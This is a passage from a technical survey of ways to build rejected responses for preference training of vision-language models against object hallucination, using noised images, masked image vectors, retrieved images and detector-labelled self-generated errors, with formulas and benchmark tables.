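$$x(k)=\sqrt{\bar\xi_k}\;x+\sqrt{1-\bar\xi_k}\;\epsilon,\qquad \bar\xi_k=\prod_{i=0}^{k}\xi_i$$

Here $x$ is the original image as an array of pixel values, $\epsilon$ is normally distributed noise of the same size, and $k$ is the number of noise steps. Each $\xi_i$ is a constant between 0 and 1, so the product $\bar\xi_k$ shrinks as $k$ grows. As it shrinks, the image fades and the noise gets stronger.

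Zhou and colleagues compute the noise level for each step as $\text{Sigmoid}(l_t)\times(0.005-0.00001)+0.00001$, which lies between 0.00001 and 0.005. If these values were $\xi_i$, multiplying them together would erase the image almost at once, so they must be the share of noise that each step adds, and $\xi_i$ must be one minus that share. If $l_t$ rises evenly from −6 to 6 over 1,000 steps, a common choice in diffusion code, the two weights in the formula are as follows.

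| Noise steps | Weight on the image | Weight on the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.96 |

Zhou and colleagues add noise for 500 steps. On this schedule, the image still dominates at step 500, but the noise dominates at step 800. The amount of noise depends on the schedule as well as the step count, so 500 steps in another paper may add a different amount.

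Zhou and colleagues illustrate the effect of noise with an image of a table setting and the unfinished sentence "In the image, there are knife and", where the correct next word is "plate". At a certain level of noise, "fork" becomes more probable than "plate". They suggest this may be because "knife" and "fork" often appear together in the training data. With more noise, "pixel" becomes the most probable word, because the model responds to the visible grain. A useful rejected response has to come from the range between too little noise and too much, and they recommend keeping the noise low enough for a person to recognize the picture easily. The illustration covers only one image, so it shows that such a range can exist but not how wide it usually is.

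### One token at a time

If the model wrote a whole answer from the noised image, its text could soon drift away from the preferred response. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by building the rejected response one position at a time. At position $i$ the model receives the noised input $x^n$ and the first $i-1$ tokens of the preferred response, and they keep the most probable next token:

$$y^{n}_{l,i}=\arg\max_{v}\;\pi_\theta\big(v\mid x^{n},\,y_{w,<i}\big)$$

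The model predicts each token from the preferred response's earlier tokens, even where its own predictions differed. If it predicts "fork" after "knife and" where the preferred response has "plate", it still makes its next prediction from "knife and plate". This technique is called teacher forcing. It gives the rejected response as many tokens as the preferred one, so the model can't learn to tell them apart by length. Most tokens should also match, which concentrates the contrast on the words that depend on the image. Because the text before every position is known in advance, a single pass through the model yields all the predictions. Producing new rejected responses throughout training therefore takes little compute. Zhou and colleagues do this because the model's errors change as it learns.

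The drawback is that the guesses may not form a coherent sentence. Amirloo and colleagues give an example where the question asks for the main subject of a photograph, and the correct answer is a parking meter on the side of a street. With 300 noise steps, the method produced an answer beginning "The image subject of the image appears a blalla meter". With 500 steps, "a closealla lot" replaced "a parking meter".

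Amirloo and colleagues explain that the method can corrupt some tokens of a phrase and leave others alone. The fragments fit this explanation if the model's vocabulary splits "parking" into "par" and "king":

| Correct text before the guess ends in | Correct next token | Guess at 300 steps | Guess at 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of the image" | is | appears | appears |
| "is a" | par | bl | close |
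| "is a par" | king | alla | alla |
| "is a parking" | meter | meter | lot |
| "a parking meter" | located | full stop | full stop |

"bl" was probably the start of "blurry", "close" the start of "close-up", and "alla" a continuation of "par", as in "parallax". Each guess is reasonable after the text the model was given, but joined together they make a word that doesn't exist.

The model gave "alla" a high probability after "par", but DPO scores it after "bl", where it is almost impossible. Amirloo and colleagues argue that the model would presumably give such text a low probability anyway, so it learns little from rejecting that text, as with the man holding "a car with long streamers" in the previous section.

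In Zhou and colleagues' ablation on LLaVA-1.5, training on the noised-image answers without the GPT-4V edits had mixed results. It lowered sentence-level CHAIR to 50.4, a smaller improvement than the edits alone gave, and worsened POPE slightly, to 85.19. Combining the two worked better than the edits alone on all eight benchmarks and lowered sentence-level CHAIR to 31.8. The ablation only compares training with and without the noised images, so it doesn't show whether 500 noise steps work better than any other number.

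Amirloo and colleagues ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.6, a stronger model, with 5,000 of POVID's edited pairs. One of their measures was their own version of MMHal-Bench, in which the judge can see the image. Adding the token-by-token answers lowered that score from 2.93 to 2.64, below the untrained model's 2.75. The share of real objects that the model mentioned also fell, from 71.8% to 69.4%, and POPE hardly changed (88.18 to 88.33). The result surprised them, and they suspect the nonsense text caused it. The different base model and smaller dataset could also have contributed, so the two tests don't settle whether the method helps in general.

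Zhou and colleagues' published formula subtracts a weighted sum of the edited and noised-image terms from the preferred term, inside a single logistic function. According to Amirloo and colleagues, the public code instead computes a separate DPO loss for each rejected response and averages the two. With the published formula, a nonsense response whose probability falls quickly would raise $z$ for the whole example, which would also weaken the push against the edited response. Averaging avoids this because each pair keeps its own weight.

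### Noise in the image features

LLaVA uses CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, to turn an image into a list of vectors. BPO adds Gaussian noise to these vectors instead of the pixels and has the language model answer from the result. Pi and colleagues call this image-weakened prompting. They treat the image as part of the prompt, so weakening it should let habits from text pretraining take over. The resulting answer becomes the rejected response, and the dataset's own answer is the preferred one.

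They track this shift on a picture of a bear. As the noise increases, the probability of "bear" falls and those of "person", "man", "people" and "woman" rise above it. The model falls back on frequent words here, whereas in the table-setting example it ended up with "pixel". Where the noise is added might explain the difference, though two examples are not enough to show this. The encoder still processes a noised photograph as a grainy photograph, while noised vectors need not correspond to any picture.

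Pi and colleagues also tested whether damaging the images was necessary by using LLaVA's answers to undamaged images as the rejected responses in one run. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MM-Vet score by 0.7 points, compared with 2.6 points for answers to damaged images, so most of the gain depended on the damage. This control is useful because training a model to prefer dataset answers over its own text could help even if its own text contained no extra errors.

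The scores by skill make it harder to attribute the gain to better vision. Recognition was almost the same with and without image damage (38.9 against 38.6), while knowledge and mathematics were higher with damage (24.8 against 21.5 and 7.7 against 1.9). The untrained model also scored 7.7 in mathematics, so part of the gain comes from a drop in the control run, which used no damage. The experiment doesn't measure hallucination.

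### Pairing two of the model's own answers

POVID and BPO both take their preferred responses from existing datasets. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, dispense with these too. Their method, SeVa, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question about the original image, and this answer becomes the preferred response.
2. The model answers the same question about an altered copy, and this answer becomes the rejected response.
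3. A filter discards the pair if the two answers are identical.
4. DPO trains the model on the remaining pairs, with the original image as the input for both answers.

The starting set had 16,000 image-question pairs. Most of the questions were about reading text in the image, such as the author's name on a book cover. The filter removed about half of the pairs because altering the image had made no difference to the answer.

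The filter compares only the wording, so two phrasings of the same correct answer would pass and train the model to prefer one of them. No step checks that the preferred response is correct, so sometimes both answers will be wrong. The method relies on the altered image usually making the answer worse.

Zhu and colleagues tried six alterations. The first mirrors the image, and the second crops a random region and enlarges it to full size. The third applies AutoAug, a ready-made set of automatic image changes, and the fourth applies the mixture of changes from MoCo, a method for training image encoders. The last two add weak or strong diffusion noise. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's scores after training on the resulting pairs, and higher is better for all of them.

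| Alteration | MM-Vet | POPE, all | POPE, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.5 | 85.9 | 81.7 |
| Mirroring | 33.7 | 86.7 | 83.9 |
| Resized crop | 33.8 | 86.8 | 83.6 |
| AutoAug | 35.0 | 86.5 | 83.9 |
| MoCo mixture | 37.0 | 86.6 | 83.7 |
| Weak diffusion noise | 37.2 | 86.7 | 83.6 |
| Strong diffusion noise | 34.6 | 86.6 | 83.3 |

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training on these pairs helps a little against hallucination, but there is almost no reason to prefer one alteration to another. On POPE, all six alterations score within 0.3 points of each other, and in the adversarial setting the two mildest do slightly better than strong noise. Zhu and colleagues conclude that medium damage is best, because mirroring is too weak and strong noise too severe. This holds for MM-Vet, where the alterations differ by up to 3.5 points.

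The results for mirroring surprised the researchers, because mirroring removes nothing from the picture. The researchers suggest that it makes text harder to read, which would matter a great deal for images of book covers and signs. In an ordinary photograph, mirroring would mainly swap left and right, so it might produce far fewer useful errors.

Cropping removes objects outside the crop but leaves the rest of the image sharp, so the model has less reason to mention blur. A description of the cropped image may then be true of the full photograph but incomplete. Using it as the rejected response would teach the model to mention more, which could improve coverage without correcting any false claim. A crop is most likely to cause a hallucination when the question is about something it removed.

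Some of SeVa's gain on MM-Vet may also come from longer answers. Zhu and colleagues found that the trained models wrote more on that benchmark, and they regard the extra detail as an improvement. On SHR, which measures hallucination rate directly, the rate fell only from 36.7 to 34.9 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.2 to 36.6 for the 13-billion one. The MM-Vet gain doesn't depend on text-heavy images. With the same number of questions drawn from MSCOCO or Visual Genome photographs, the smaller model scored 34.4 and 34.1, well above its starting point.

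STIC (self-training on image comprehension; Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) also has the model write rejected responses from corrupted images. Amirloo and colleagues, who regard it as conceptually close to their own method, quote its published MM-Vet score of 45.0 for LLaVA-1.6 and measured 43.9 for the original model in their own tests. Because the two scores come from separate evaluations, the one-point gap is weak evidence that STIC helped. The comparison includes no STIC results on hallucination, and it doesn't separate the effect of the corrupted images from that of the rest of the training.

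### Choosing the dose

SeVa also includes the most direct test of how much noise to add. Zhu and colleagues generated rejected responses with different numbers of diffusion steps, trained a model on each set, and compared the models' MM-Vet scores. They put the best range at "possibly between 500 and 800" steps, and used 800 for the final 7-billion-parameter model and 500 for the 13-billion-parameter one.

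Zhu and colleagues also measured the reward margin, the quantity $z$ in the DPO loss, during training and found that it grew with the number of noise steps. This helps explain why heavy damage works less well, because training quickly separates very different answers and the pair's weight then falls towards zero. They call the more useful pairs hard negatives because the wrong answer is close enough to the right one to be difficult to reject.

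If the image is altered too little, the model still answers correctly, and the rejected response is either identical to the preferred one or a harmless rephrasing of it. Identical answers are easy to discard automatically, as in SeVa, but detecting rephrasings would require comparing meanings.

The parking meter example shows what happens when an image is noised too much. Amirloo and colleagues also had the model complete the sentence "The main subject of the image is" normally, without the token-by-token method. Given the image with 300 steps of noise, it described a blurry photograph of what looked like a room with a doorway. At 500 steps, it described a close-up of a digital or pixelated texture. Given the original image, it correctly named the parking meter.

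Answers like these make poor rejected responses. A model given a sharp photograph is unlikely to call it a pixelated texture, so training it not to do so changes little. The model can also learn to identify the rejected response from words such as "blurry", without using the image. POVID's published loss creates a worse problem. It scores the rejected response with the noised image, so the remark about pixels is accurate and training would push the model away from it.

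The model could already no longer recognize this photograph at 300 steps, well below SeVa's best range. Amirloo and colleagues conclude that a single noise setting may not suit every image. A large animal in the middle of the frame presumably stays recognizable under more noise than a fork at the edge of a table, and a question about the whole scene stays answerable under more noise than one about a sign. Partly for this reason, they prefer to hide parts of the encoded image from the model instead of adding noise, an approach the next section covers.

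Two other studies bear indirectly on how much to damage the image, though they test rejected images, which the first section described, and not rejected responses. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of rejected image on LLaVA-1.6 and measured the share of responses with a hallucination on Object HalBench. The rate was 4.9% with 500 steps of diffusion noise, 5.8% with random crops, 7.8% with rotation, 9.4% with an all-black image and 10.9% with an unrelated image. Leaving out the image comparison gave 9.2%, so the black and unrelated images did not help on this measure. Fu and colleagues conclude that the damaged image should stay similar to the original, and among different amounts of noise they also found 500 steps best. *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes several copies of an image, each with the same proportion covered at random, then chooses the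 copy that CLIP rates least similar to the original, on the grounds that it has lost the most important content. This conflicts with *CHiP* less than it seems to, because *CHiP*'s results concern how much of the picture to damage, while *PEA-DPO*'s rule decides which part to remove once that amount is fixed.

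## Completing a correct answer with visual evidence hidden or replaced

Noise damages the whole picture and gives the developer little control over where the answer goes wrong. The model may describe the noise instead of the scene, or its answer may diverge from the correct one in the first few words and never return to it. POVID's token-by-token generation keeps the two answers aligned, but it can produce words that don't exist. Guided completion handles the visual evidence and the text of the answer separately. The developer limits or replaces the visual evidence the model receives and keeps part of the correct answer, so that the model writes only the missing pieces.

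### Masked image vectors and unfinished sentences

Amirloo and colleagues call their version bias-driven hallucination sampling, or BDHS. It needs only correct answers from an ordinary instruction dataset and the model in training. The pixels stay as they are. BDHS instead restricts attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier parts of its input when it writes the next token. It blocks attention to most of the vectors that represent the image, so the model has to fall back on its language habits. The procedure runs as follows:

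1. A program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each image vector and hides the vector if the number falls below a threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.99, each vector has a 1% chance of staying visible, so about 20 would remain out of 2,000.
2. It splits the correct answer into sentences and cuts each one at a random point.
3. If a sentence begins with "yes" or "no", the program swaps the word for its opposite half of the time. Otherwise the model could often guess the rest of a short answer from its first word.
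4. The model completes each sentence up to the first full stop.
5. The program joins the completed sentences and compares the result with the correct answer. If the two are too similar, it draws a new mask and new cutting points and tries again.

In step 4, the model works from the prompt and the masked image (together $\tilde x$), the correct sentences before the current one ($y_{w,<k}$), and the part of sentence $k$ that the program kept ($y_{w,k,1}$):

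$$\tilde y_{k,2}\sim\pi_\theta\big(\cdot\mid\tilde x,\;y_{w,<k},\;y_{w,k,1}\big)$$

The earlier sentences always come from the correct answer, even where the model has already written a false ending for them. No completion depends on another, so the model can write them all in parallel.

Amirloo and colleagues illustrate the method with a picture of oranges on a dining table.

| Kept from the correct answer | Correct ending | Model's ending |
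|---|---|---|
| "…a wooden dining table on which" | "a bowl filled with oranges is placed" | "a pile of oranges has been neatly arranged" |
| "The bowl appears to be in the center of the table" | Full stop | "and the oranges are arranged in a circular pattern around it" |
| "In addition," | "more oranges are scattered around the table" | "there is a single banana on the table" |

The banana is a typical object hallucination, since bananas often appear near oranges. The example also shows two side effects of the design. The second rejected sentence mentions "the bowl", which the text never introduced because the first rejected sentence replaced the bowl with a pile. A reader could notice this without the picture. The second cut also fell at the end of a sentence, where the model could only add words. The rejected response has 49 words and the preferred one 36. BDHS has no step that balances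 lengths, so late cuts could make rejected responses longer in general, and the model could learn to prefer short responses rather than accurate ones.

The threshold controls how far the model's answer strays from the image. For the photograph of a parking meter from the previous section, the model wrote "a mailbox" at a threshold of 0.98 and "a fire hydrant" at 0.99, both plausible things to find on a pavement. With every vector hidden, it wrote "a person's face". Amirloo and colleagues found that values close to 1 worked best with LLaVA-1.6, and they suggest this is because the model encodes images with many redundant vectors.

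### The similarity test

To compare the two answers in step 5, BDHS uses an off-the-shelf model that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning. It discards a candidate if the cosine similarity between the two vectors exceeds 0.97, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This catches harmless rephrasings. For example, the model with full access to the image described a jetliner as "red and blue" when the correct description was "blue and red".

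Over 74% of the candidates passed on the first attempt, and over 90% passed within four. On the fifth and last attempt, the model writes a whole answer from the masked image with no correct text to guide it, and BDHS accepts the answer regardless of its score. The least controlled rejected responses therefore come from the questions whose answers are hardest to change.

The test measures how much an answer differs from the correct one, but a different answer can still be true. When asked for the subject of a photograph of Big Ben, the model answered, at a threshold of 0.98, that it was a clock tower with a blue sky behind it. This is vaguer than the correct answer but may well be accurate, in which case training would push the model away from a true statement. The pass rate can also mislead. When Amirloo and colleagues tried BDHS with noised images instead of masks, over 99% of the answers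 passed, mostly because they were remarks about blur.

The BDHS ablations support keeping part of the correct answer. When LLaVA-1.6 was trained on whole answers that it wrote from masked images, its score on the image-judged version of MMHal-Bench fell from 2.75 to 2.25 at a threshold of 0.98 and to 2.51 at 0.99. With guided completion, the scores were 2.68 and 2.71. Guidance recovered most of the loss, but neither version beat the model before this training on this measure, though POPE and coverage improved. BDHS also takes little enough compute to run during training, with the current model writing fresh completions, and this raised the score to 2.99.

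### Continuing without any image

At a threshold of 1, BDHS hides the whole image and the model continues each sentence from text alone. Amirloo and colleagues argue that leaving part of the image visible produces more realistic hallucinations. The parking meter example fits this, but the benchmark results are less clear. Hiding the whole image gave a slightly better image-judged MMHal-Bench score than a threshold of 0.99 (2.80 against 2.71) and nearly the same POPE score and coverage. It did worse on LLaVA-Bench, which tests the quality of open-ended answers (84.2 against 86.3).

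The main weakness of continuing blind is that the text alone may determine the right ending. When BDHS hid the image and removed the guidance, 7% of the answers were still too similar to the correct one. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that these answers were easy to guess or that LLaVA-1.6 had memorized them, since it had seen the same examples in earlier training. The same weakness led the blind model in Lu and colleagues' experiment to write a true sentence about a kite.

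### Filling the gaps from another photograph

Replacing the image avoids both blindness and visible damage, because the model answers from a sharp picture that happens to be the wrong one. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RE-ALIGN*, use this approach on 11,000 images from LLaVA-Instruct:

1. A strong vision-language model writes the preferred response from the original image.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, replaces words for objects, attributes and relations in that response with blanks.
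3. A search ranks the other images in the set by how similar their encoded vectors are to the original's.
4. A vision-language model fills in the blanks while looking at the most similar image.
5. If the completed text has a similarity below 0.95 to the preferred response, it becomes the rejected response. Otherwise the model tries the next image in the ranking, and the method drops the example if none of the top images works.

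The published example is a photograph of children playing football. GPT-4o mini blanked out 12 words or phrases in the correct answer, and the completion changed six of them. Young people became young boys, and the girl about to kick the ball became a boy. Cars along the edge of the field became chairs, and two other balls became two other boys. The other two changes, from "field" to "grassy field" and from "play" to "kick", are probably true of the original picture.

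Because the blanks sit in the middle of sentences, the words on both sides stay the same, and the two responses are closer to a minimal pair than those from BDHS. But the fixed words can clash with the new content. The rejected response has chairs "parked" along the edge of the field because the original sentence was about cars. As with HALVA's phrase replacements, the new word has to suit both the sentence and the scene, but this method doesn't enforce that.

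The text and pseudocode disagree on two details of the method. The pseudocode reverses the similarity condition, keeping candidates at or above the threshold. That would select the near-copies, so the condition in the text must be the intended one. In the text, a hallucination-prone model fills in the blanks, but in the pseudocode the strong model that wrote the preferred response does this, so it is unclear which model's errors the rejected responses contain.

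Xing and colleagues add a second loss term that uses the retrieved photograph as the rejected image, like the rejected-image losses described in the first section. Their ablation trains on the same data with and without this term to show the effect of the rejected text alone.

| Model and training | POPE, random | POPE, popular | POPE, adversarial | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained | 88.14 | 87.23 | 85.10 | 31.6 |
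| Rejected text only | 88.18 | 87.30 | 85.23 | 30.9 |
| Rejected text and rejected image | 88.65 | 87.43 | 85.16 | 32.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, untrained | 88.83 | 87.93 | 86.43 | 47.6 |
| Rejected text only | 88.93 | 88.03 | 86.47 | 46.8 |
| Rejected text and rejected image | 90.55 | 89.20 | 87.03 | 48.3 |

The rejected text alone raised POPE by a negligible 0.04 to 0.13 points and lowered MM-Vet slightly. Most of the improvement came from the image term. But POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, and the preference data includes long captions, which might mainly affect descriptions. Xing and colleagues report no CHAIR or coverage scores, so the effect on descriptions is unknown. They also have no run that fills the blanks without any image, which would show whether retrieving a similar picture is worth the extra step.

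### Hiding the parts the model relies on most

BDHS randomly chooses which vectors to hide, while HDPO, the method in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), chooses them using the model's own attention. HDPO also makes rejected responses in two other ways, each aimed at a different cause of hallucination.

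Visual distraction hides the image vectors that LLaVA-1.5 attends to most as it writes. The method measures how much attention the position being written gives to each image vector in the model's second layer, averaged over the layer's attention heads, and keeps the 500 vectors with the least. LLaVA-1.5 encodes an image as 576 vectors, so this hides the other 76, or about 13%.

The model writes the whole answer in this state, without a correct text to follow, so the preferred and rejected responses differ in much more than the hallucinated details. Many of the preferred responses were much longer than the rejected ones. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite these longer responses to match the length of the rejected ones, so that the model would not learn to prefer longer answers.

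They also compared this method directly with noise. The next table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B after training on 6,000 pairs of each kind. The noise condition used 800 diffusion steps.

| Training data | Sentence-level CHAIR | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 35.1 | 51.8 | 86.1 |
| Answers from noised images | 62.8 | 47.5 | 58.7 | 86.2 |
| Answers without the most attended vectors | 48.2 | 32.0 | 57.3 | 87.1 |

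Both kinds of data made the model mention more of what was in the picture, but only the attention-based data also reduced hallucination. This is the most direct evidence for controlling what the model sees instead of adding noise to the whole picture. But the comparison covers only one noise level, 800 steps, which is at the heavy end of the range that Zhu and colleagues recommended.

The second kind of rejected response in HDPO targets long answers. Fu and colleagues take a correct description of over 300 tokens, delete the last two sentences and have LLaVA-1.5 continue from the rest. The model tends to finish quickly without adding much, so they insert a phrase such as "In addition" or "It should also be noted that" to prompt more detail. They do this three times, which keeps the two answers at about the same average length. They do not describe withholding the image here. The errors come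 from the model's tendency to hallucinate late in a description, which Lu and colleagues' method also exploits. If the prompting phrases stay in the text, they will appear more often in rejected responses than in preferred ones, and the model being trained could learn to tell the two apart by the phrases instead of the hallucinations.

For the third kind, Fu and colleagues use GPT-4o mini to change details of a correct description, then put the resulting false statement before the question. The vision-language model's misled answer becomes the rejected response. The false statement stays in the prompt during training, so the model learns to give the accurate description despite it.

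The ablation removes one kind of data at a time, in a fixed order. The results are given as CHAIR and the F1 score on AMBER's yes-or-no questions.

| Training data | Sentence-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 14.2 | 74.5 |
| Misled answers | 51.2 | 15.1 | 78.1 |
| Misled answers and long continuations | 28.4 | 7.5 | 78.9 |
| All three | 16.6 | 5.1 | 84.1 |

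Training on misled answers alone did not improve descriptions. Adding the long continuations nearly halved the sentence-level hallucination rate, so they helped descriptions more than any other part of the mixture, at least when the parts were added in this order. Some of the improvement could come from the larger amount of data, which grew from about 6,000 pairs to 12,000 and then 22,000.

Two further tests use settings that resemble the training data. When the prompt asked for 800 words, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 45.1% to 21.4%, and coverage stayed about the same (54.4% and 54.7%). When a false statement preceded the question, the share fell from 85.1% to 52.0%. GPT-4o mini wrote these false statements the same way it wrote those used in training, so this test is easier than one with an unfamiliar kind of conflict. Fu and colleagues used the model trained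 on all three kinds of data in both tests, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the matching kind. They also list not checking the rejected responses as a limitation.

### Removing one object from the picture

A kitchen photograph without its sink still looks like a kitchen, and a model may mention the sink anyway. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, build rejected responses from this tendency. They call a picture that provokes it a hallucination-inducing image, and they make such images separately for each model:

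1. GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects named in words, searches a photograph for 80 kinds of object, the same ones that CHAIR uses. The method keeps the kinds that it finds with high confidence.
2. For each kind, the program masks every instance it finds and searches again, until the detector finds no more. One photograph can therefore produce several masked copies, each lacking a different object.
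3. The model describes each masked copy 10 times, with some randomness in the choice of words.
4. The copy counts as hallucination-inducing for that model if at least five of the 10 descriptions mention the missing object.

Step 4 filters out accidental mentions and keeps pictures on which the model consistently makes the error. A picture that reliably causes the error in one model may not cause it in another, so a developer has to repeat the search for each model.

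The model then writes both answers itself, sentence by sentence. A program extracts the objects each sentence mentions, and GroundingDINO checks whether they are in the masked picture. The method looks for minimal pairs, in which two answers share the same text up to a certain sentence, where one continues accurately and the other mentions an absent object.

BDHS and Re-Align generate the rejected response from altered visual evidence but score it during training with the original image as input. Yang and colleagues instead use the masked image as the training input for both the preferred and rejected responses, so the rejected response is one the model actually writes given that input. They also argue that Re-Align's retrieved images make weak contrasts, because much of the preferred response may still be true of a similar image, and because retrieval may not preserve the scene that triggers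 the hallucination.

They report reducing hallucination rates on standard benchmarks by up to 92% compared with the untrained models, and improving on the best earlier methods by up to 38%. These are the largest gains among several comparisons, so they do not indicate the typical gain.

The restriction to 80 kinds of object leaves out false attributes and relations, along with most of the things people photograph. The method also relies on GroundingDINO for both masking and checking. If the detector overlooks a small object, the object can stay visible after masking, and the check can then label a true mention of it as a hallucination. Even when masking works, a blank patch above a kitchen counter may be good evidence of a hidden sink, so a model that mentions the sink may be making a guess that a person might also make. If the patches are noticeable, the model could learn to say less only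 about pictures with patches in them, which would do little to reduce hallucination on ordinary photographs.

### Removing visual words from a chain of reasoning

Some newer vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and hallucinations can begin there. Kong, Fang and colleagues found in *Reasoning Matters* (2026) that ordinary DPO on whole responses mostly improves the final answer. When they trained on pairs that shared their reasoning and differed only in the answer, the hallucination rate was close to that of DPO on whole responses, and hallucinations were still more common in the reasoning than in the answers. In their data, answers contained no hallucinated objects when the reasoning contained none.

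Their method, RC-DPO, therefore makes a damaged chain of reasoning. It leaves the image intact and removes words from the model's text:

1. The model writes an ordinary response, with reasoning and an answer.
2. For each token of the reasoning, the method adds up the attention that it gives to the image, averaged over all layers and heads. A high total suggests that the token carries visual information.
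3. It deletes the 20% of tokens with the highest totals.

To see how this enters the training, write $c_w$ for a good chain, $c_l$ for the damaged one, $a_w$ for the preferred answer and $x$ for the image and question. The log-ratio of the probabilities of giving the same answer after each chain splits in two:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_w,a_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(c_l,a_w\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(c_l\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,c_w)}{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,c_l)}$$

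The first term compares how probable the two chains are, and DPO on whole responses already trains it. The second compares how well each chain supports the answer. Kong and colleagues give it a loss of its own, measured against the reference model in the usual way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,c_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid x,c_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,c_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid x,c_l)}\right)$$

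They add this term to the ordinary DPO loss with a weight of 0.1. Both halves of the pair contain the correct answer, and training raises its probability after the good chain relative to its probability after the damaged one. The term resembles a loss with a rejected image, except that the model's own reasoning takes the image's place.

The damaged chain is missing a fifth of its tokens and is often ungrammatical, but it contains no deliberate falsehood. This matters less in the new loss, where the chain is only a condition and the model is not learning to avoid writing it. In the ordinary DPO loss, however, the damaged chain is part of the rejected response, and the model can recognize it by its broken grammar. That response also contains the model's original answer, which may be correct.

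Kong and colleagues found that removing 20% of the tokens worked better than removing less or more. They suggest that a smaller cut leaves too weak a contrast and a larger one destroys the structure of the reasoning. The hallucination rate rose most when they left out the new loss, and it also rose without the attention-guided deletion or the search for good chains. On Object HalBench, the full method lowered the share of responses containing hallucinations by 7.4 to 15.0 points across four reasoning models. The scores do not measure coverage, although a separate evaluation by GPT-4 found no general loss in description quality.

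### What the methods cost

| Method | Who writes the false or damaged text | Outside tools | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDHS | The model in training | A text-similarity model | Up to five rounds of completion per answer |
| Re-Align | A vision-language model with a retrieved image | GPT-4o mini, an image encoder and a text-similarity model | About $90 in fees for the dataset |
| HDPO | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o mini for false statements and rewriting | Generating and rewriting 22,000 pairs |
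| HII-DPO | The model in training | GroundingDINO | Ten descriptions of every masked picture, for each model |
| RC-DPO | The model in training, with tokens deleted afterwards | A verifier that scores reasoning | 30 rounds of search for each good chain |

Re-Align's $90 is less than a cent per image, because GPT-4o mini is cheap and the images come from an existing collection. RC-DPO needs very little computation for each rejected response, which requires one ordinary answer and its attention weights. Most of its computation goes into the preferred responses. To produce them, the model explores many chains of reasoning by Monte Carlo tree search, which extends the most promising partial attempts, and a verifier scores the results for visual accuracy, logic and a correct answer. The model first needs supervised training on 10,000 examples so that it writes its reasoning in separate steps.

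## Collecting the model's own errors with detectors

Editing text and damaging images are both ways to provoke errors. A developer can also collect the errors that a model already makes when it answers questions about intact images. LLaVA-1.5 makes plenty of them, so false statements are easy to come by and the difficulty lies in recognizing them. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times about the undamaged image, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the answers differ.
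2. A program extracts the claims in each answer, usually the names of objects.
3. A judge checks the claims. It may be a detector, a classifier or a language model.
4. Each answer or sentence gets a label (accurate or hallucinated) or a score.
5. The developer pairs a better answer with a worse one.

The preferred and rejected answers come from the same model, so they share a style, and neither contains the odd phrases that an editor can leave behind. Researchers disagree about whether a model also learns more from its own errors. Because the errors weren't planted, a detector has to find them, and the labels are only as reliable as that detector.

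### SENTINEL

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, apply this procedure one sentence at a time. Their method, SENTINEL, works as follows:

1. The model receives an image, a request for a detailed description and a context, which is empty at first. It writes several candidates for the next sentence and stops each one at the full stop.
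2. A parser turns each candidate into triplets. "A little black cat sits on a chair next to a table" gives (cat, is, little), (cat, is, black), (cat, sit on, chair) and (chair, next to, table). The program keeps the concrete nouns, here the cat, the chair and the table.
3. Two detectors, GroundingDINO and YOLO-World, search the image for each object by name.
4. If both find the object, it counts as factual. If neither does, it counts as hallucinated. If they disagree, it is uncertain, and the method ignores it.
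5. A sentence with a hallucinated object becomes a candidate for the rejected response. A sentence whose objects are all factual can become the preferred response.
6. The program stores a pair together with the image, the request and the context. It then adds the preferred sentence to the context and returns to step 1, until the model ends its description.

As an invented example, suppose the context is "A woman stands at a kitchen counter" and the candidates for the next sentence are "The woman is chopping carrots beside a kettle", "The woman is chopping carrots beside a toaster" and "A window lets in some light". If both detectors find everything except the toaster, the toaster sentence is the rejected response, and either of the others could be the preferred one. Peng and colleagues choose the kettle sentence because it mentions the woman, who is already in the context. Using only unconnected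 sentences, like the one about the window, as preferred responses gave almost the same hallucination rate but lowered the score on MM-Vet, the test of general ability, from 32.6 to 31.6, even with 14,000 pairs instead of 8,600.

The loss is DPO with the context treated as part of the input. This is equivalent to ordinary DPO on two longer answers that share their opening and stop after the sentence where they diverge, because the shared tokens cancel. For comparison, Peng and colleagues also trained a model on 8,600 pairs of whole captions, one assembled from clean sentences and the other from hallucinated ones. On Object HalBench, 10.1% of that model's responses contained a hallucination, compared with 4.3% for SENTINEL and 52.7% for LLaVA-1.5 without either kind of training.

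The method needs no human labels. About 4,000 images from Visual Genome supplied the training data, and the program did not use their annotations.

### Stopping the first error

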